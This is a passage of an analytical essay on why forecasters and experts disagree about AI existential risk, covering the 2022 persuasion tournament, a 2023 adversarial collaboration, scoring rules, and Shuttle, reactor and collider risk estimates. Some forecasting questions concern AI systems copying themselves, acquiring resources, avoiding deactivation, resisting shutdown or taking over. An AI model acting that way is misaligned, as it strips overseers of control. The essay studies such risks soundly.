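Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as for forecasts.

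In this tournament, the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. These are the figures titotal compared with the graduates' answers. The median probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. Neither group persuaded the other much. The experts gave higher figures for every cause of extinction, but the gap was widest for AI.

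According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups often agreed about how AI would develop in the next few years. This makes their disagreement harder to settle, because short-term developments that both groups expect will have a likelihood ratio near 1 between their views.

Critics suggested simpler explanations. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Damien Laird, wrote that team members posted less and less as the tournament went on. Another, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though the organisers say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. These criticisms all imply that more knowledgeable and engaged participants, given more time, would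 have moved closer together.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested that idea in April and May 2023 through a 22-person adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

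The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on the case for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other group had given for its own view.

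| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 167. The debate caused little of this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out. One did so because they had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another sceptic's estimate rose only because the original contained a typing error.

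The project tested whether careful discussion brings people who disagree together. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the medians are not a survey of expert opinion. The result counts against the simpler explanations for what happened in the tournament, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He granted that critics can always ask for more engagement, but saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not. His argument is reasonable, although 11 people on each side is a small sample. *Risk Analysis* published a journal article on the project in 2025.

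### What the best question would change

The participants and organisers looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. They came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The most effective question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

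The researchers measured how far a question would reduce disagreement by pairing every sceptic with every worried participant and taking the median of the 121 pairs. For this question, the median pair was two people called Blake and Yael in the study.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
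| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers expect the answer to cut the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Their estimate uses a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities, which combines Blake's and Yael's forecasts. Weighting the two gaps in the table by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a slightly smaller reduction. The difference seems to arise because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applied the resulting percentage to the gap in points.

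Even this modest narrowing depends on whose forecast of METR's findings is right. Under the reflection principle, neither Blake nor Yael can expect the answer to move their own estimate on average. The average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points if Yael is right that METR has a 31.5% chance of finding the abilities, and 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right. The whole expected reduction comes from the possibility that Yael's forecast is too high.

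If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will move further apart in percentage points. Their estimates would move closer mainly if METR finds nothing, which would reassure Yael and hardly affect Blake. The median sceptic would react much more strongly than Blake to a positive finding, going from 0.1% to 1%, but sees only a 1% chance of such a finding. No sceptic at 0.1% can consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above.

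Some popular topics mattered less than the researchers had expected. Learning whether the American economy grows by at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government requires testing of AI systems before release, would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Many participants thought 4% growth would be neither very surprising nor clearly related to the risk.

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. If three of five named researchers on AI alignment halved their estimates by 2030, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates at all. One explained that since these researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them if they revised it. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the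 median superforecaster would give AI extinction at least a 5% chance in 2030.

Following a trusted person who changes their mind can be sensible, because they probably had a reason. The researchers think this is more likely than conformity. But when each side trusts different people, the same announcement is strong evidence to one side and no evidence to the other. On average, the question about alignment researchers would have increased disagreement more than any other question.

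### A thousand years and a wider set of harms

The two groups differed in their headline figures but agreed on some other forecasts. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the human population falling by at least half, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

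| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in these thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each row gives medians from separate answers, so the columns don't add up exactly. The worried group puts nearly all the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The groups differed in the same way on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that businesses and governments would take time to adopt new systems.

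Some of the agreement arises because the question about severe harm covers more than existential catastrophe. The sceptics' estimate of 7.6% for severe harm before 2100 is more than sixty times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, so nearly all of that probability must come from lesser harms. Their median estimate that people would misuse AI in a way that greatly lowered well-being was 4%, higher than the worried group's 2%. Both groups think AI could do great damage, but they still disagree about whether it is likely to kill everyone soon.

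A dispute about timing is easier to settle than one about what AI will do eventually. If humans still firmly control events in 2070, the worried group's forecasts will look poor, and if AI has taken over by then, the sceptics' forecasts will. Observations could show which group forecast better centuries before the thousand years end, though not by 2030. If AI does take over, the evidence might come too late to be useful.

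The headline figures also depend on the study's definition of an existential catastrophe. It counted human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars (about 1% of output in 2022), or the population below one million, for at least a million years. These thresholds are much more precise than "the permanent loss of humanity's potential", but nobody could confirm such a collapse until a million years had passed.

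The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the definition of existential catastrophe in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' summary of the project. His estimates resembled those of the worried group, except that he thought human extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome in general. He found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. If AI permanently seized power and left ten million people alive in a productive economy, this would not be an existential catastrophe under the study's definition, though many people who fear AI would consider it one.

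Greenblatt also found the question about AI replacing humans hard to interpret, because it was unclear whether it would count as replacement if people followed the advice of AI systems that truly served them, or gradually merged with machines. The organisers accept that their definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures.

A broader definition would reduce the disagreement but fall far short of removing it. The researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which doesn't depend on whether a few people survive in remote places. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with more than a hundred under the narrower definition.

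### Agreeing in advance what an event would mean

To carry out Blee-Goldman's proposal for agreed precursors of catastrophe, rival camps would write down in advance how probable each precursor is under the high-risk view and under the low-risk view. That fixes the likelihood ratio, so nobody can choose a more convenient one afterwards.

Suppose the two groups agree on several independent precursors. Each has a 50% chance of happening by its deadline if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if one isn't. A precursor that happens multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10, and one that doesn't roughly halves them. The table starts from each group's initial median.

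| Result | Worried estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No result yet | 25% | 0.1% |
| One precursor happens | 77% | 1% |
| Four happen | 99.97% | 91% |
| One fails to happen | 15% | 0.05% |
| Six fail to happen | 0.7% | 0.002% |

The worried person's odds are 333 times the sceptic's in every row. The ratio stays constant because they agree about what the evidence means, so both multiply their odds by the same number. Their estimates move in the same direction and become close in percentage points once enough results push both near 0% or 100%. After a single alarming event, though, they would be further apart in points than before, so a government could not rely on shared evidence to produce a quick compromise.

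Real precursors are rarely independent. An AI that can evade shutdown is probably also good at writing other AI software, so the second finding adds less evidence than the first. The 2023 study covered only single events, so it can't show how people would respond to several surprises at once.

It is also hard to word a precursor so that both sides accept the result. Alex Lawsen, who commented on the report, suggested that people were imagining different versions of the same event. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture one that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a minor case that only technically meets the definition. One sceptic said METR's finding might mean little because the abilities might be barely present, AIs might not be using them outside tests, and the news would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

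Wording a question carefully can also lose the original idea. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. But when this was turned into a question about whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate the tendency by 2030, the median participant in each group would have ignored the answer. One participant said this would not be very difficult to demonstrate, and another said the result depended entirely on who was judging.

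In other fields, such exercises have had mixed results in changing minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars on whether their own collaborations with opponents had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had changed their mind, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way. Several said they had learned when each theory applied. That outcome is harder to reach for people who disagree about whether a single event will happen.

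### What the newest survey can say about change

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of risk. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even if people took practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

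These figures describe a less severe kind of event than extinction, so they can be much higher even over a much shorter period. A catastrophe in this survey meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Carlsmith's comparison with Hurricane Katrina implies that the hurricane cost around $170 billion, so a disaster on that scale would qualify. A sceptic who gives extinction from AI a 0.1% chance by 2100 could therefore agree with every number in the survey.

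The survey also can't show whether events since 2023 have moved anyone's estimate, because it involved different people, asked about different harms and covered a different period. The range given for the highest figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, is for the panel's average and doesn't show how widely individual experts disagreed. The paper warns that the results summarise beliefs and are not tested frequencies.

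To measure a change, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question before and after an event. The 2023 study makes this possible because its participants recorded their estimates and how they expected to revise them. Most of its cruxes have a deadline in 2030. A positive finding could settle the question about METR earlier, but a negative answer can come only at the deadline, and that answer accounts for most of the expected agreement between Blake and Yael. The events of 2025 and 2026 could therefore have supplied all of the alarming evidence but only part of the reassuring evidence.

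Summaries of earlier surveys can also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median, and they don't give the superforecasters' 0.38% alongside it.

### Weak evidence or stubborn people

If two groups still disagree after months of discussion, the evidence may do little to distinguish between their views, or it may distinguish well and the groups may fail to respond to it. Only the first would keep perfectly rational people disagreeing. Under screening, the evidence would not distinguish between the views at all, but evidence that distinguishes slightly can also be too weak to close a large gap.

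The forecasts from 2023 mostly support the first explanation. Participants' answers about how they would respond to the best available question implied only a small reduction in disagreement, even if everyone responded as they said. The sceptics also said they would change their estimates in response to evidence, and their median would have risen tenfold after an alarming report from METR. Some worried participants responded to events by lowering their estimates after governments began to take AI seriously.

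The researchers asked participants what their estimate would be if an event happened, then calculated what it should be if the event didn't happen, so each pair of estimates obeys Bayes' rule by construction. These forecasts show how people with those views would update if they were consistent, but some participants may update differently.

The failure of eight weeks of debate to bring the two groups together is harder to interpret. An ideal reasoner would learn from observations but not from arguments, because it would already have thought of every argument. Ordinary people do learn from arguments, so we might expect their estimates to move somewhat. But both groups could already state the other's case well, and they may have taken it into account long before the project ended. Or they may have understood it but given it too little weight because it came from the other side. We can't tell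 which explanation is right from the medians, since they would look the same in either case.

The groups also differed over what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group gave theoretical arguments more weight. This difference stemmed from their reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Someone can keep either starting point without ignoring evidence, because the starting point affects how they should interpret it.

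The recorded forecasts can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a sceptic said they would move from 0.1% to 1% if METR reported the dangerous abilities. If METR reports them and the sceptic stays at 0.1%, the sceptic has failed to update. If the sceptic moves to 1%, they have updated as they said they would, but their estimate is still 25 times lower than the worried group's median for the same situation.

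## Whether estimates can be checked before the event

A person can revise an estimate exactly as they said they would and still be wrong. Researchers usually test a forecast against the outcome, but they can't do this for human extinction. They have instead looked at how accurate forecasters are on other questions, and compared earlier estimates for unprecedented disasters with what happened when those disasters came.

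### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Under the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, the same forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry, and scores closer to zero are better.

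If a rare event happens, a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance gets a far worse logarithmic score than one who gave it 1%, but their Brier scores are nearly the same, at about 1 and 0.98.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither the logarithmic score nor the Brier score can expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always reports the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

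These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. G's floor of 1% matters for only one question in a hundred, and even there it barely worsens G's score. On the rest, both scores depend on luck, because some forecasters happen to get more surprises than others, and this affects the scores far more than G's floor does.

Most tournaments give everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those questions would affect both equally and cancel out. The number of questions needed is roughly

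N = (1.645 × spread / advantage)²

The advantage is how much better F scores per question on average. The spread is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on one question, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% confidence. With the Brier score, F's expected advantage on an event of probability p below the floor ε is (ε − p)², which averages ε³/3 over all questions. With the logarithmic score, the average is about ε²/4. If both answer the same questions, the spread is about ε²/√3 for the Brier score and ε/2 for the logarithmic score.

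| With a floor of 1% | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Spread, different questions | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Questions needed, different questions | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Spread, same questions | 0.005 | 0.00006 |
| Questions needed, same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

The table gives 2 billion where the essay has a hundred million because the essay leaves out constant factors. Giving both forecasters the same questions lowers the number needed to roughly 100,000 under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a tournament of only such events would need about 1,000 questions. That would be a lot of work, but it could detect the exaggeration, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "simply empirically undetectable".

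A calibration test can expose a large exaggeration even faster, and without a second forecaster. Suppose someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this was 0.99^300, or about 5%. If each event's true chance was one in a million, it was almost certain that none would happen. The number of events needed is about 3 divided by the forecast, so testing a forecast of 0.1% takes 3,000 events, and testing a forecast of one in a million takes 3 million. The events also have to be independent. Three hundred questions about banks failing in the same year might all depend on whether there is a financial crisis.

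Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters habitually inflate small probabilities, and that skill at judging bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over to human extinction. Tests like these could show whether the first part of the objection is right, but not the second. Adding more questions would not resolve the second part, because it concerns how closely any of the events asked about resemble extinction.

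Reciprocal scoring allows forecasts to be scored before the outcome is known, by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. The 2022 persuasion tournament used it for long-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, it has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The tournament's medians are now public, so future participants could start from those, and their estimates might move closer together without any new evidence about AI.

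### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

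Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
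| AI performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because the outcomes are far from independent. Anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would have been wrong about all four, so the evidence is closer in strength to a single surprise.

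The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

These results weaken one piece of advice in the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gave the tournament's extinction estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters did better than subject experts. In this tournament the superforecasters did no better than the experts overall, and they did worse on the AI benchmarks.

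Accuracy on the 38 questions also had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. If the most accurate participants had clustered around a high or low estimate, that estimate would have deserved more weight. The lack of such a pattern isn't strong evidence, because there were only 38 questions and many of their outcomes had similar causes. For now, the short-term record gives no reason to favor either the experts' 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

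Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will be right until the first catastrophe, so success on such questions is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

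### Odds for the Space Shuttle

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of a disaster before the first one happens. NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, part of the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

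The next table compares these estimates with others and with the Shuttle's full record. The formal analyses come from a chart in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
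| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Partial risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Actual losses, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| NASA's later estimate for flights in 2011 | 1 in 90 |

The 24 safe flights before Challenger favoured the managers' figure over the engineers', but only by 1.27 to 1. The loss of the 25th flight favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. Over all 135 flights, including the loss of Columbia in 2003, the likelihood ratio is about 260,000 to 1 in the engineers' favour. The flight record therefore settled the dispute, but nearly all of the evidence came from the two disasters.

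NASA's estimate for the first flights comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which applied a model built with 30 years of experience to the Shuttle as it had been at various dates. Published accounts of the result differ slightly. Benjamin and his co-authors reproduce 1 in 12 for the first flight, whereas *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a newspaper report of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. The newspaper's figures imply only about a 7% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so either the early crews were lucky or the hindsight estimate is somewhat too high.

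The managers did not get their figure from a better model than the engineers had. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes how NASA resisted probabilistic risk analysis before the accident. But a careful analysis would also have given too low a figure. Benjamin and his co-authors reran the later model without what the two accidents had revealed. They found that the actual risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis of the known dangers would have given.

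Benjamin and his co-authors found a similar pattern in other rockets. They put the total risk of early flights at about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz, and at about three times for the American Atlas. The two risks were almost equal for the American Delta, because its designers had already replaced parts that failed in its predecessor, Thor. Five of Thor's first ten launches had ended in the loss of the rocket. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have exposed many of its early faults.

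For rockets, analysts can correct for causes of failure they have missed by looking at how much earlier analysts missed. This requires a reference class that includes hundreds of rocket failures, and even then the correction ranges from almost nothing to a factor of ten.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the Shuttle and AI differ only in degree, since Challenger's engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The engineers did have to use judgement, but they had designed the part that failed, a rubber seal called an O-ring, and they could inspect the boosters that came back from earlier flights. Six months before the accident, one of them warned in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe. They were worried about a particular mechanism that had already left visible damage. Beard and colleagues cite a proposal by Gordon Woo to use such near misses systematically,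 by asking how they might have ended differently. This can supply evidence before the first disaster, provided people agree on what counts as a near miss.

### What the reactor study missed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took three years and cost about $4 million, was a much more thorough attempt to estimate an unprecedented risk. American commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melting, but this record put only a weak upper limit on the risk. Even if a core melted on average once every 2,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 90% chance of no melting in 200.

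The researchers therefore estimated the probability of a core melt from the probabilities of smaller failures. They used event trees to follow what could happen after an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, depending on which safety systems then worked. They used fault trees to trace the failure of each safety system back to pumps, valves and human mistakes, for which they had data. Combining the probabilities gave about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a chance of 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, and thought they were unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the total.

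Benjamin and colleagues report that by 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The size of the study's error depends on what we count.

| What counts | Observed rate | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |
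| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Each melted core (three at Fukushima) | 1 in 3,000 | about 7 times |
| Without Chernobyl | about 1 in 7,500 | about 3 times |

Chernobyl should arguably be left out, because the study did not examine its type of reactor. The last row is approximate, since a strict comparison would also leave out the operating years of other reactors of that type. Chance also accounts for some of the difference. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. Even the rate of 1 in 5,000 is within the study's stated uncertainty.

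The estimate was good for an event that had never happened in the type of plant it covered. Its main weakness was the list of causes. Benjamin and his co-authors attribute only Fukushima to a danger already known to analysts. Counting that accident alone gives a rate from known causes of 1 in 15,000, close to the study's figure. The control room at Three Mile Island lacked instruments that would have shown the operators what was happening. The operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions that risk analyses of the time did not include.

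The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since written that fault trees gave realistic odds only if there were enough data and the engineers were imaginative enough to find the important ways a system could fail. In a later comparison of five American plants, the commission advised caution about any estimated rate of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because of the remaining uncertainties in the method.

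The experts polled for an earlier study had much less information. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that a 1957 report used their answers to put the chance of a major reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. They had in mind an accident far worse than a melted core, so the figures above can't be used to test their estimate. The government agency responsible for nuclear power admitted at the time that nobody knew the exact probability or ever would.

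### Allowing for a mistaken argument

An estimate based on a theory is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A risk report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is P(X|A) multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, plus the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

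Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in a million, so the reader's overall estimate is about a thousand times the report's. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same allowance for error would have lowered the estimate only to 9.99%.

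A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though such mistakes can kill.

An estimate can be wrong because of an error in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory, model and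 calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 99.7% chance of being right.

Extreme estimates need unusually reliable arguments, because allowing for a flaw in the argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% for an AI catastrophe is flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the overall figure becomes about 0.05%, some 2,500 times higher. Someone whose argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9%, but who allows a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% risk in that case, should give an overall estimate of about 91%.

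The formula does not provide P(X|not A), which has to come from another argument or a guess. When P(X|A) is tiny, the result may depend almost entirely on that value. The estimate then varies with the framework, even if the original calculation was precise. Ord and his co-authors accept that their own argument might be wrong, but show that even a reader who is 90% sure it is wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

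### The collider and the cosmic rays

Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. They suggested that its collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the planet, or produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Nobody had ever run such a powerful collider, so there was no record of safe operation to base an estimate on.

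A safety study for an earlier American collider put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and his co-authors count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk the study reported.

The study did not account for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005. Thomas's argument that survival still counts as evidence might make the omission less serious. In any case, the corrected risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. A safety argument can be flawed without the danger being real, which is a reason to keep P(X|not A) well below 100%.

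Ord and his co-authors calculate how small the second term would have to be for the new collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destruction given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and called for more work. The limit of 1,000 deaths is illustrative, and the result changes in proportion to it.

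They found a 2008 analysis of black holes by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano more promising because it does not depend on a single argument. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, the black hole should be unable to shed its electric charge. Even if that is also wrong, observations of dense stars limit how quickly it could grow. The next table shows how adding arguments changes the second term of the formula if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

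| Risk of disaster if every argument fails | With one argument | With three independent arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Within each column, the estimates still differ by a factor of a thousand, depending on a guess that nobody can check. But with three independent arguments, even someone who assumes the worst gets an estimate of one in a billion. People with very different frameworks can then agree that the risk is extremely low, though not on the exact number.

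The result holds only if the arguments are independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one mistaken assumption undermines all three, the figure in the bottom right corner rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10,000. The first two arguments both rely on current theories of black holes, so they might well fail together.

Cosmic rays, which are particles from space that strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, provide a different kind of evidence. Many have much more energy than any collider can produce, so if such collisions could destroy a planet or star, they should have done so many times. But whatever a cosmic ray creates usually flies on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth, while something made in a collider's head-on collision could move slowly enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough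 to stop a fast black hole. If black holes of this kind could destroy the Earth quickly, they would have consumed these stars long ago, but astronomers see many very old ones. In the remaining cases, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first.

People could observe the old stars before anyone switched the collider on. Those stars would be far less likely to have survived if the collider's collisions were dangerous than if they were harmless, so the likelihood ratio is far from 1, and screening does not hold. To get similar evidence about AI, researchers would need a record of places where superhuman AI had already appeared many times, and nobody has found one.

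## When an unstable probability changes what should be done

A government usually needs to know only whether a catastrophe is probable enough to justify a particular precaution. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree about that.

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk with probability p. If the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the measure lowers the average loss by p × r × L. It is worth taking if this is more than it costs, which means

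p > C / (r × L)

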